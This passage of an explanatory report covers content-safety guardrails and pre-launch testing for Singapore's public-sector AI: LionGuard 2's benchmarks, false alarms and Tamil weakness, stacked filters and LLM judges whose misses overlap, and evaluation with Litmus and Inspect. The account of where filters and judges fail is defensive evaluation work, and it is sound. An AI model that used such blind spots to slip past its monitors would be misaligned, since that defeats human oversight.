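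If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/21, or about 0.05. GovTech's illustrative blocking threshold of about 0.67 would be right only if blocking a harmless text were twice as bad as letting a harmful one through. That might suit a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but it would hardly suit one that people ask about self-harm. Few teams can say exactly how bad each error is, but even a threshold that looks neutral depends on a judgement about this. The agency that runs the application should make that judgement because it knows its users.

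The next step is to work out how many flags the threshold will produce. Take an invented filter with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate, and an application that receives 100,000 messages. The results depend heavily on how many of those messages are harmful:

| Harmful messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 31% |
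| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 4% |

A public service chatbot is probably nearer the bottom of this table than the top, because most people who ask it about subsidies have genuine questions. At a base rate of 1%, more than two thirds of the flags are wrong, even though the filter's rates look respectable.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the application does with a flag. If it blocks the message, it turns away 1,980 people with legitimate requests. If staff spend two minutes on each of the 2,880 flags, the review takes 96 hours. Logging the flags takes little effort but doesn't stop anything. The same filter can therefore be good enough for logging but too unreliable for blocking, which is a good reason to use several thresholds, as GovTech suggests.

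### Stacking filters

The invented filter, here called A, can also illustrate GovTech's Swiss cheese argument with numbers. The base rate stays at 1%, and a second filter, B, has the same recall and false alarm rate as A. The application flags a message if either filter flags it.

| | Harmful messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | 1,980 |
| A and B, independent errors | 10 | about 3,920 |
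| A and B, with B missing half of what A missed | 50 | about 3,920 |

If the filters' misses are independent, B catches 90 of the 100 messages that A missed. But if both filters have trouble with the same messages, B may catch only 50. In both cases, the false alarm rate nearly doubles if false alarms are independent. It rises from 2% to 3.96%, which is 2% + 2% minus the 0.04% of harmless messages that both filters flag.

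The second filter also produces many more false alarms per catch. Filter A produces about two for every harmful message it catches. Filter B adds about 22 for each extra catch if the two filters' errors are independent, and about 39 if it misses half of what A missed.

GovTech's sensible answer to this problem is to set each filter for precision and rely on the filters together for recall. Suppose stricter thresholds reduce each filter's recall to 70% and its false alarm rate to 0.3%. If their errors are independent, the two filters together miss 90 harmful messages and raise about 590 false alarms. That is slightly better recall than filter A had alone, with less than a third of its false alarms. If B instead misses half of what A missed, 150 harmful messages get through, which some applications could still accept because there are so few false alarms.

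The value of stacking guardrails depends on how much their errors overlap. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether the layers that protect AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance. Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) provides some of the best evidence so far. Yang collected 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block, and used them to compare a layer of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text with four language models, each acting as a judge.

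Two judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Each judge therefore missed about half of what the other missed, so the less favourable case in the table is realistic. Combining the rules with a judge worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% and the judge 10.5%, but both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Pairs of judges from different companies had no clear advantage over pairs from the same company.

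Yang also added a set of rules that cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. The new rules did not improve a stack that already had three judges, because the judges had caught the same actions. A filter's score when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add to a stack.

These results come from a fixed set of agent actions, not chat messages. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, too few to prove that their errors are independent. If the pattern holds for chat, an agency that wants a second check for harmful content should choose one that works differently from the first. Even a simple list of banned words might add more than another language model, as long as the list itself catches a fair share of harmful messages.

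The cheese comparison also fits Sentinel imperfectly, because its filters mostly look for different harms rather than acting as successive layers against the same one. If LionGuard misses a hateful message, PromptGuard will catch it only by accident. Running LionGuard on both the message and the reply gives it two chances, but with the same blind spots. The false alarms still add up. If five filters each independently flagged 2% of harmless messages, nearly 10% of harmless messages would trigger at least one.

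Agencies still have reason to use more than one guardrail. In October 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean regulator, announced a guide for testing agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms, and AsiaOne headlined its report *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). But an agency has to test its filters together on the same messages, because it can't calculate the safety of the stack by multiplying their separate miss rates.

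### Whether 95% accuracy makes a system 95% safe

GovTech's claim that 95% accuracy makes a system at least 95% safe becomes less reliable as harmful messages become rarer. When 1% of messages are harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate, while filter A's false alarms lower its accuracy to 97.9%. A filter with 95% accuracy makes 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 messages, and those mistakes could include missing all 1,000 harmful messages.

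The claim rests partly on the idea that filters behave more predictably than language models. If a filter always gives the same text the same score, developers can reproduce test results, but a harmful text that gets past the filter once will get past it every time.

A corrected version would be that an output filter with 95% recall stops at least 95% of harmful replies. This holds under three conditions:

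- The developer measured recall on replies like those that the application actually produces, with its current model and in its users' languages.
- The application sends every reply through the filter and blocks everything that scores above the threshold from the test. A warning or a log entry doesn't count.
- The claim covers only the kind of harm that the filter looks for. A filter for obscene language provides no protection against leaks of personal data.

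An input filter with 95% recall would let through 50 of 1,000 harmful requests. GovTech leaves these to the model, which may refuse to answer. If the model refuses 90% of the 50, five get harmful answers. But whatever made the filter miss a request, such as unfamiliar slang, may also make the model less likely to refuse it. If the model refuses only half of the 50, then 25 get harmful answers. In both cases at least 95% of the harmful requests fail, so the claim's "at least" is correct if the 95% refers to recall rather than accuracy.

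People who adapt to a filter lower its recall, so a figure measured before launch may not last. On live traffic, recall is harder to measure than precision. Staff can measure precision by reviewing the flagged messages, but the misses are among the messages the filter didn't flag. In the example with filter A, 100 of the 97,120 unflagged messages are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful message. A team can find more by sampling heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and can then weight the results to represent all the traffic. Even a test on 100 harmful texts gives only a rough estimate. If a filter flags 95 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

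## LionGuard 2, a filter built for Singapore's languages

LionGuard 2 is Sentinel's filter for harmful content. GovTech developed it with the Singapore University of Technology and Design to work on Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, which borrows from Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of "chionging", which adds an English ending to a Chinese word for rushing. One Singlish slur for Indian nationals is the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, so a filter trained mainly on American English is unlikely to flag it.

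### The first version and the problem of labels

Foo and Khoo built the first LionGuard from comments on HardwareZone, a Singaporean forum, and Singapore's sections of Reddit. They chose 138,000 comments, half of them from threads that were likely to contain abuse, and used three language models to label each one. At a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard caught 81% of the harmful comments (its recall), and 63% of the comments it flagged were harmful (its precision). OpenAI's filter had a recall of 56% and a precision of 74%.

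Foo and Khoo also paid 95 workers who understood Singlish to label about 12,000 of the comments, with three workers labelling each one. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe for only 52.9% of the comments. A filter's score therefore measures agreement with one set of labels, and other reasonable people would label many of the texts differently.

### What counts as harmful

LionGuard 2 has six categories of harm, four of them with two levels of severity:

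| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Discriminatory remarks | Hate speech |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for minors | Explicit |
| Self-harm | Thoughts of self-harm | Self-harm or attempted suicide |
| Misconduct | Socially unacceptable | Illegal |
| Insults | No levels | |
| Violence | No levels | |

The definitions follow Singapore's laws and norms. Hate covers only attacks on people for traits that the constitution or the national guidelines on fair employment protect, such as race, religion and age. Sexuality is not among them, so a slur against gay people counts as an insult.

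The definitions are also broad. Swearing about a long queue counts as level 1 misconduct, and factual sex education counts as level 1 sexual content. A health chatbot will get questions about contraception, and any government service will get complaints with swear words. An agency that wants to answer them can't block everything LionGuard 2 flags.

### Training data and labels

Most of the training texts are comments from the same forums. To cover the way people write to chatbots, Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to rewrite some comments as questions or commands. They also added texts from public English data sets. They tried translating the comments into Malay and Tamil, but the translations made the filter worse. When they trained it only on Tamil translations, its F1 on the Tamil part of their benchmark, RabakBench, was 21.2%, compared with 50.9% when trained on the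 original Singlish. They suspect the translations lost some of the abuse or the context. The final training set contains Chinese, Malay and Tamil only where people had mixed them into Singlish.

Language models also labelled the texts, after the developers checked which models agreed best with people (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Localization*). Six Singlish speakers and six models labelled the same 50 texts. For each person in turn, the developers compared that person's labels and each model's labels with those of the other five people. A model did well if it matched the five at least as closely as the person did. The best three were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

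These three models labelled every text, and the developers discarded any text on which the models disagreed. That worked better than a majority vote, but it probably removed many borderline cases. The developers also removed near-duplicates, some examples of the most common kinds of harm, and, to raise recall, many harmless texts. This left 26,207 texts, 13% of them harmful.

### From a text to a score

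LionGuard 2 scores a text in two steps. First, an OpenAI model turns the text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, even in different languages, so a filter trained on Singlish can also flag a threat in Chinese.

A small neural network with 0.85 million parameters then turns the embedding into scores. It is the only part that GovTech trained. In an early trial, the developers compared this design with LlamaGuard 3, an open filter from Meta with 8 billion parameters, which they trained further on Singlish for 16 hours. LlamaGuard scored four points higher on RabakBench's Singlish texts and slightly lower on the developers' own test set. The small network does well partly because OpenAI's much larger model does most of the processing when it produces the embedding.

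The network produces one overall score for whether a text is harmful, as well as scores for each category. A category with two levels has two scores:

p1 = probability that the text reaches at least level 1

p2 = probability that the text reaches level 2

A text at level 2 has also reached level 1, so p2 can't be greater than p1. Suppose a comment's scores for hate are p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.3. If the scores are calibrated, there is a 30% chance that the comment is hate speech, a 50% chance that it is discriminatory but falls short of hate speech (0.8 − 0.3), and a 20% chance that it is neither. An application could use the two scores to warn about level 1 content and block level 2 content.

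### The RabakBench benchmark

The benchmark RabakBench is named after a Singaporean word for something extreme. To build it, Chua and colleagues first gathered 1,341 Singlish texts. Some are forum comments or chatbot queries based on such comments, and others come from an automated search for texts that five existing filters misjudged. The three models that had labelled LionGuard 2's training data then labelled these texts by majority vote. GPT-4o mini translated every text into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using sample translations that language professionals had approved, which brought the total to 5,364 texts.

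The developers checked the labels and translations against human judgement. The models' agreement with people averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language experts rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. Malay averaged 4.09 and Chinese 3.83, but Tamil only 2.49. Each translation keeps the label of the Singlish original, so if a Tamil translation loses the insult, the text still counts as harmful, and a filter that correctly lets it through is marked wrong.

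A filter that does well in English can fail in other languages. WildGuard, an open filter, averaged 86.1% on English benchmarks in its developers' tests. On RabakBench it scored 78.9% in Singlish, 39.0% in Malay and 2.3% in Tamil. The texts have the same content in each language, so harder content can't explain the drop, although poor translation may explain part of it in Tamil. The effect of Singlish is harder to isolate because RabakBench has no standard English version.

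### LionGuard 2 against other filters

Tan and colleagues tested LionGuard 2 and its rivals at a threshold of 0.5. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, on their own test set and on RabakBench:

| Filter | Own test set | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 77.0 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 69.1 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 57.1 | 69.6 | – | 21.1 | – |
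| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | 53.8 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54.7 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| Google Model Armor | 36.8 | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| LlamaGuard 4 (open) | 26.5 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 73.0 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (open) | 27.1 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 47.3 |

Tan and colleagues' paper reports LionGuard 2's Chinese and Malay scores inconsistently. One table gives 87.8% for Chinese and 78.4% for Malay, but the comparison with other filters swaps them, even in the conference version of November 2025. The first order is right. GovInsider's report on the launch also gives 88% for Chinese and 78% for Malay. Chua and colleagues give Google's filter 68.0% for Chinese and 74.3% for Malay, and the comparison has almost the same two numbers under the opposite headings, so its Chinese and Malay headings must be swapped for every filter.

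LionGuard 2 scored highest in every language tested except Tamil, where LlamaGuard 4, Google's filter and even the older LionGuard did better. Other filters also led in Tamil on two further Singaporean benchmarks.

LionGuard 2 led on two of four English benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests, with a perfect score on the second. But both contain only harmful texts, so a filter that flagged everything would also get a perfect score. LionGuard 2 fell behind on the two benchmarks that include harmless texts, which suggests that it raises too many false alarms. On BeaverTails it scored 73.7%, against 76.4% for Amazon's filter. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark it scored 70.5%, below every rival, while LlamaGuard 3 scored 82.2%.

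### What an F1 of 88.1% means in messages

RabakBench can easily hide false alarms because 76.6% of its texts are harmful. Of the 1,341 Singlish texts, about 1,027 are harmful and 314 harmless. Tan and colleagues give only an F1 for LionGuard 2 on these texts, and very different combinations of mistakes would produce the same 88.1%:

| Recall | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | False alarm rate | F1 |
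|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 205 | 17 | 5% | 88.1% |
| 88% | 122 | 122 | 39% | 88.1% |
| 95% | 51 | 213 | 68% | 88.1% |
| 100% (flags everything) | 0 | 314 | 100% | 86.7% |

A filter that flagged everything would have an F1 score on RabakBench within two points of LionGuard 2's in Singlish and well above it in Malay and Tamil, so a high F1 on this benchmark is weak evidence that a filter is good.

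A low F1 is more informative. OpenAI's filter scored 64.0% in Singlish, which means it missed 53% of the harmful texts if it flagged no harmless ones, and about 45% if its flags were no more precise than random ones. The filter is therefore weak in Singlish, whatever LionGuard 2's false alarm rate.

The same problem affects a test with typing errors. Tan and colleagues added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case to the Singlish texts. LionGuard 2's F1 fell only from 87.1% to 85.6%, while that of OpenAI's filter fell from 64.0% to 52.2%. But the first LionGuard's score rose from 58.4% to 64.2%, even though garbled texts are no easier to judge. The errors probably made the first LionGuard flag more texts, which raises F1 when most texts are harmful.

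### Evidence on false alarms

A smaller test gives a better idea of the false alarm rate. Native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil wrote its 391 cases, many of them deliberately tricky. LionGuard 2 had the highest F1 score in Chinese (85.0%, against 82.6% for Microsoft's filter) and in Malay (81.4%, against 73.1%), but Microsoft's filter scored slightly higher overall across the three languages.

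Tan and colleagues also report accuracy and the number of harmful cases, so we can calculate the errors if they used the standard formula for weighted F1. In Chinese, LionGuard 2 caught 91 of 98 harmful cases but flagged 10 of 19 harmless ones. In Malay, it caught 113 of 139 and flagged 8 of 27. Across both languages, it flagged 18 of 46 harmless cases, or 39%. The sample is small, and the rate for ordinary messages should be lower because the writers deliberately made some of the harmless cases borderline.

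An outside test in *SEA-Guard* (2026), a paper about a competing filter for Southeast Asia, produced similar rates. The test covered eight languages, including these two:

| Filter | English F1 | English false alarm rate | English AUC | Malay F1 | Malay false alarm rate | Malay AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 69.7 | 40.7 | 73.9 | 69.3 | 35.5 | 71.6 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 73.9 | 14.3 | 82.8 | 67.1 | 12.0 | 76.8 |
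| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 64.6 | 8.6 | 78.2 | 60.2 | 7.4 | 78.0 |
| Google Model Armor | 47.8 | 8.3 | 67.2 | 41.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |

AUC is the percentage chance that a filter scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one, so 50 is no better than guessing. It doesn't depend on the threshold. LionGuard 2 has a lower AUC than the two open filters in both languages. A higher threshold would reduce its false alarms, but LionGuard 2 would miss more harmful texts than these filters do at the same false alarm rate, at least over much of the range of false alarm rates.

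This comparison is somewhat unfair to LionGuard 2. The filter's broad definition of harm probably explains some of the false alarms, since a text with a swear word may be harmless under another definition. GovTech also built the filter for Singlish, which is not among the eight languages. Still, many people write to government services in standard English. If the filter flags 40% of their harmless messages at a threshold of 0.5, an agency could not use it to block messages at that setting.

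### How much the local data helped

The best evidence for localisation (adapting a filter to local language and norms) is still that training on local comments gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English data. Training on both raised the score only to 81.5%. The developers had relabelled the English data under their own definitions of harm, so differing definitions are unlikely to explain the gap. Part of it may come from style rather than language, because many of the test texts are forum comments, like most of the local training data.

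The comparison with rival companies' filters is less fair. The same four people wrote the papers on LionGuard 2 and RabakBench, and the same three models labelled the texts for both. LionGuard 2 therefore learned to reproduce the judgements that count as correct on RabakBench, while its rivals learned other definitions. RabakBench also includes texts chosen because Amazon's, Microsoft's or OpenAI's filter, LlamaGuard 3 or the first LionGuard got them wrong. LionGuard 2's mistakes weren't used to choose texts, but this second advantage is probably small, since those of Google's filter and LlamaGuard 4 weren't used either, and these two did no better in Singlish than most of the filters whose mistakes were.

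*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) raises another criticism, that RabakBench's forum texts mostly reflect people talking to each other instead of to a language model. RabakBench also includes chatbot queries, but these only partly address the problem. An agency would learn more from a few hundred labelled messages sent to its own chatbot.

### Tamil and the category scores

Tamil is one of Singapore's four official languages, but LionGuard 2 supports it only partially. It got 44 of the 108 Tamil cases from native speakers right, fewer than the 54 expected from tossing a coin. In *SEA-Guard*, its AUC in Tamil was 54.8%, close to chance, with a false alarm rate of 39.0%. The filter would therefore give Tamil speakers little protection and still flag many of their harmless messages. All the embedding models Tan and colleagues tried did poorly in Tamil, and machine translation made the results worse,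 so they plan to look for better Tamil texts.

LionGuard 2 is also much worse at identifying the kind of harm than at detecting that a text is harmful. On RabakBench, its F1 by category ranged from 77.2% for level 1 sexual content to 40.0% for violence. For thoughts of self-harm it was 58.9%, slightly below the 61.4% for OpenAI's filter. An agency that wants to show a helpline number to people at risk needs to look at the self-harm score rather than the overall F1.

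The overall score can also contradict the category scores. On 43,075 texts from five benchmarks, the overall score flagged about 4% that no category score flagged. For Singlish texts in RabakBench, the figure was 10%. In these cases the application can block a message but can't tell the user why. Another 0.7% of the texts, or about 300, were flagged by a category score but not by the overall score. Some of those 300 may be harmful, and they would get past an application that uses only the overall score, so Tan and colleagues' conclusion that no harmful text escapes because of the mismatch doesn't follow.

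### Dependence on OpenAI and the later versions

LionGuard 2 works only with OpenAI's embedding model. If OpenAI changes or withdraws the model, GovTech will have to retrain and retest the filter. Anyone who runs the public version also has to send every message to OpenAI, which is a drawback for a government that wants to protect its citizens' data.

Replacing the embedding model isn't easy. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on embeddings from five other models, and the best reached only 64.2% on Singlish in RabakBench, against 88.1% with OpenAI's. But the open alternatives may be better than this suggests. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding, scored 87.2% on the developers' own test set, ten points more than OpenAI's model. However, Qwen3-Embedding's scores in Chinese, Malay and Tamil are identical to those of another company's model, so the results may contain a copying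 error.

GovTech has since released two more versions. According to GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard*, a demonstration page with code, version 2.1 uses a closed embedding model from Google. This gives agencies a second supplier, but their messages still go to a foreign company. The lite version uses EmbeddingGemma, which Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card* describes as an open model with 300 million parameters. An agency can run it entirely on its own computers. GovTech's listing on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, gives the lite classifier's size as 259,000 parameters, which is also smaller. GovTech's pages for the two versions give no test results. Because the embedding model matters so much, LionGuard 2's scores don't show how well either version works.

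Newer open filters now score about as well as LionGuard 2. In the latest version of Chua and colleagues' comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard averages 82.3% over RabakBench's four languages, with 83.3% in Tamil, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard averages 81.7%. LionGuard 2's scores average 80.2%. These gaps are too small to rank the three, since scores for the same filter can differ by several points between the two papers. All three also score below the 86.7% that a filter would get by flagging everything. But gpt-oss-safeguard was simply given RabakBench's definitions of harm as instructions, so training a filter on local comments may no longer be necessary. Qwen3Guard has 8 billion parameters and gpt-oss-safeguard has 20 billion, so both need more computing power than LionGuard 2.

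Local definitions and test texts are still needed to tell whether a general filter works in Singlish. The texts can also be used to test the language models themselves. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* gives models 50 texts from RabakBench to see whether they refuse harmful requests, and the models refuse 88% of the time on average.

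## Testing before launch with Singapore's Litmus and the UK's Inspect

An evaluation before launch estimates how often an application will go wrong, so developers can fix the faults or delay the release. Singapore's government teams can use Litmus for this. The UK's Inspect is available to anyone and works with almost any language model.

### Litmus and Project Moonshot

GovTech's *Litmus* describes a testing service for public sector generative AI applications, such as chatbots and document-processing tools. A team connects its application and chooses which tests to run. Litmus offers a standard set of officially approved tests for common risks, and GovTech says teams can also design their own tests, with simulated users who work through a whole task. For a benefits chatbot, a simulated user might ask about eligibility, mention her savings three messages later and then ask how to apply.

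Litmus can also run automatically in a pipeline, the series of automated steps that software teams usually use to build, test and release new code. A team can set it to run whenever a developer saves a change to the shared code or releases a new version. This suits AI applications because a small edit to a chatbot's instructions, or a new model behind it, can alter answers that nobody meant to change. A pipeline test normally ends in a pass or a fail, and a fail can stop the release, so the team has to decide beforehand how many bad replies it will accept.

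As with Sentinel, the developer portal's "proof of concept" label for Litmus is probably out of date, because GovTech advises agencies to test their systems with Litmus before launch. GovTech does not appear to have published figures on how many faults the tests find or miss, so outsiders can't tell how far to rely on a pass.

Developers outside the government can use Project Moonshot, a similar open-source toolkit from IMDA. IMDA released it as an open beta in May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). It combines red teaming with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* reports that an organisation only has to connect its application and choose from preset criteria. GovTech contributed a tool for recognising vulgar Singlish.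 Another version, IMDA's *moonshot-cicd*, runs inside a release pipeline, as Litmus does.

Singapore also publishes advice on what to test. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) offers voluntary guidelines that draw on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. But preset tests and general guidelines can't cover facts that only the agency knows, such as who qualifies for a particular benefit, so the team has to write its own evaluation for those.

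### How Inspect works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect for Python in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main components, and each run produces a log (AISI, *Inspect*).

The dataset is usually a table with two columns. The input column holds the questions or tasks, and the target column holds either the right answer or guidance for grading the reply. AISI's introductory example is based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a person understands that someone else holds a false belief. In one sample question, Hannah moves a sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. Since Hannah moved the sweater herself, the model can answer correctly without recognizing a false belief. Such questions are useful for comparison, but a dataset made up only of them would not test whether a model understands false beliefs.

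The solver is the procedure that turns each input into a reply. The simplest one, called generate, sends the question to the model and collects the answer. Developers can also chain solvers. In the Sally-Anne example, the chain prompts the model to reason step by step, generates an answer and then has the model criticise it. A solver can also run a conversation over several turns or give an agent tools. The same model may therefore score differently with a different solver.

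The scorer compares the reply with the target. For one-word answers such as "pantry", it can check whether the texts match. Longer replies can be correct in many wordings, so the scorer often passes the question, the target and the reply to another language model, the grader, which marks the reply as correct or incorrect.

The log records the run, and a viewer shows the overall result and individual samples, so a person can check why a reply failed. An outside evaluator can also check the developer's result if the developer shares the log file.

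With Inspect, a developer can repeat an evaluation on a different company's model by changing one name in the command. Inspect can also test agents. It can apply rules for approving their tool calls, run their code in an isolated sandbox, and let a person attempt the same tasks for comparison.

### A small evaluation of a benefits chatbot

Imagine that a government offers a heating grant to people aged 67 or over with savings below £10,000, and that applications close on 31 March. A team wants to know whether its chatbot explains the rules correctly. It starts with a table of questions:

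| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| I'm 70 and have £6,000 saved. Can I get the heating grant? | Yes, if you apply by 31 March |
| I'm 66 and have no savings. Can I get it? | No, applicants must be at least 67 |
| My mum is 80 and has £12,000 in the bank. Does she qualify? | No, her savings are too high |
| Can I apply in April? | No, applications close on 31 March |
| I'm 68. Will I get the grant? | That depends on savings, which must be below £10,000 |

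The last question checks whether the chatbot guesses when the user has left out something important. The team saves the table as a file and writes a short program:

```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.dataset import csv_dataset
from inspect_ai.scorer import model_graded_fact
from our_chatbot import ask_chatbot

@task
def heating_grant():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("heating_grant.csv"),
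        solver=ask_chatbot(),
        scorer=model_graded_fact(model="provider/grader-model")
    )
```

The team has to write its own solver, ask_chatbot, because Inspect's built-in generate solver would call only the language model and bypass the chatbot's search, instructions and filters. The ask_chatbot solver sends each question to a test copy of the chatbot and returns the reply. The scorer uses a separate model as the grader, because a model that gets a rule wrong when answering may make the same mistake when grading.

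Suppose the team writes 60 questions and the grader fails five of the replies. The team finds three causes in the log. Two replies were correct, but the grader failed them because their wording differed from the target. Another two gave an old savings limit because the chatbot's search had found last year's page. In the fifth, the chatbot told a 68-year-old that he would get the grant, without mentioning savings. The team makes the targets clearer, removes the old page, and instructs the chatbot to ask about savings. It then runs the evaluation again, and all 60 replies pass.

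That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the team has just corrected the chatbot using these same questions. A fairer test would use questions the team did not use for the corrections. The team should still run the original questions at each release to check whether earlier faults have come back.

### What a pass proves

Even with new questions, a perfect result leaves room for failures. Suppose a chatbot gives bad replies to a share p of all questions. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing n of them in a row is:

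(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, this comes to 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A chatbot with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. A team that sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. In a service with 10,000 conversations a day and one question in each, that could still mean 100 failures a day. The same calculation gives these limits for other numbers of tests:

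| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good approximation of the limit. The true rate could be far below it, or zero. Whether 100 failures a day would be acceptable depends on what goes wrong. An awkward sentence does little harm, but a chatbot that wrongly tells 100 pensioners a day that they don't qualify for a grant could cost them money.

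The limit applies only if the tests resemble real use. Staff who write test questions tend to spell correctly and ask one thing at a time, whereas a real user may describe a whole family's circumstances in one long message. If such messages make up a tenth of the traffic and none of the tests, the 300 passes don't measure how well the chatbot handles them. Running 30 questions ten times each shows how much the chatbot's answers vary between runs, but it tests only 30 situations, not 300.

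Automatic testing at every release adds another problem, because a team can rerun a failed suite until it passes by chance. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time at random has a 37% chance of passing a suite of 100 tests without a single failure. If the team reruns the suite whenever it fails, the chance of passing within three attempts is about 75%, even though the chatbot is no better. The team should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

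Small test suites are also poor at detecting improvement. A team would need about 2,300 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. With 100 tests of each, a change from two failures to one could easily be luck.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Running thousands of tests is practical only if a model grades most of the replies, and the grader's errors then affect the result. Its accuracy can be measured like a filter's, by recall (the share of bad replies it marks as failing) and the false alarm rate (the share of good replies it marks as failing).

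Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are bad, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly fails 2% of the good ones. The measured failure rate is then:

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, or 2.88%

This is nearly three times the true rate. In 10,000 replies the grader fails 288, of which only 90 are bad. The other 198 are false alarms, as happens with any filter when the base rate is low. The size of the distortion depends on the true rate:

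| Replies that are bad | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% |
| 1% | 2.88% |
| 2% | 3.76% |
| 10% | 10.80% |
| 50% | 46.00% |

A team that halved its bad replies from 2% to 1% would see the measured rate fall by less than a quarter, and might conclude that its work had achieved little. Even a perfect chatbot would have a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 tests without the grader recording a failure. But when more than about 17% of replies are bad, this grader's misses outnumber its false alarms, so the measured rate is too low.

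Hand-checked samples can correct the result. One method is to have people label some replies, use the labels to estimate the grader's recall and false alarm rate, and work backwards:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

With the numbers in the example, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) gives the correct failure rate of 1%. But when bad replies are rare, the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. Assuming a false alarm rate of 2.5% instead of 2% would give a failure rate of 0.4%, and assuming 1.5% would give 1.6%. Estimating a false alarm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 human-checked good replies.

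It is usually better to check the replies from this test. The team reads all 288 that the grader failed and finds that 90 are really bad. It then reads a random 1,000 of the 9,712 that the grader passed. Ten of the 9,712 are bad, so the sample will contain about one, which scales up to about ten. That brings the total to about 100 in 10,000, or 1%. If the sample happened to contain three, the estimate would be 1.2%, which is still much closer than the grader's 2.88%. The team reads 1,288 replies in all, less than half the number needed for the formula to work well.

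Hand-checking depends on people agreeing about what counts as a bad reply. People often disagreed about the forum comments used for LionGuard. Answers about benefits should be easier to judge because the rules are written down, but people may still disagree about whether a correct answer is clear enough to be useful.

### Ready-made evaluations and what the public sector needs

Writing good tests takes time, so AISI also offers a shared collection, Inspect Evals. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described "dozens" of evaluations at its launch in 2024, and the collection now has more than 200. They cover subjects such as coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and general knowledge. AISI built the collection with two non-profit organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and accepts outside contributions. Before the collection existed, many organisations had programmed the same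 benchmarks separately, without checking one another's work.

METR, Apollo Research and the safety institutes of other governments also use Inspect, and some of those institutes have contributed code to it. AISI used an internal version of Inspect Petri, a related tool, when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra before release, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety. But the ready-made evaluations may not suit a benefits office, even though Inspect is popular among experts on frontier models.

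Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked into this question for agents. In a review published in January, they drew on research about public administration to decide what a benchmark should offer a government, and then checked 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks against these criteria:

- The benchmark consists of meaningful tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of a real process do.
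- The tasks are realistic, and together they represent the whole job in the right proportions.
- The tasks occur in the public sector or have to meet the same requirements.
- The results include the cost of running the agent.
- The results include a measure of fairness between groups of people.

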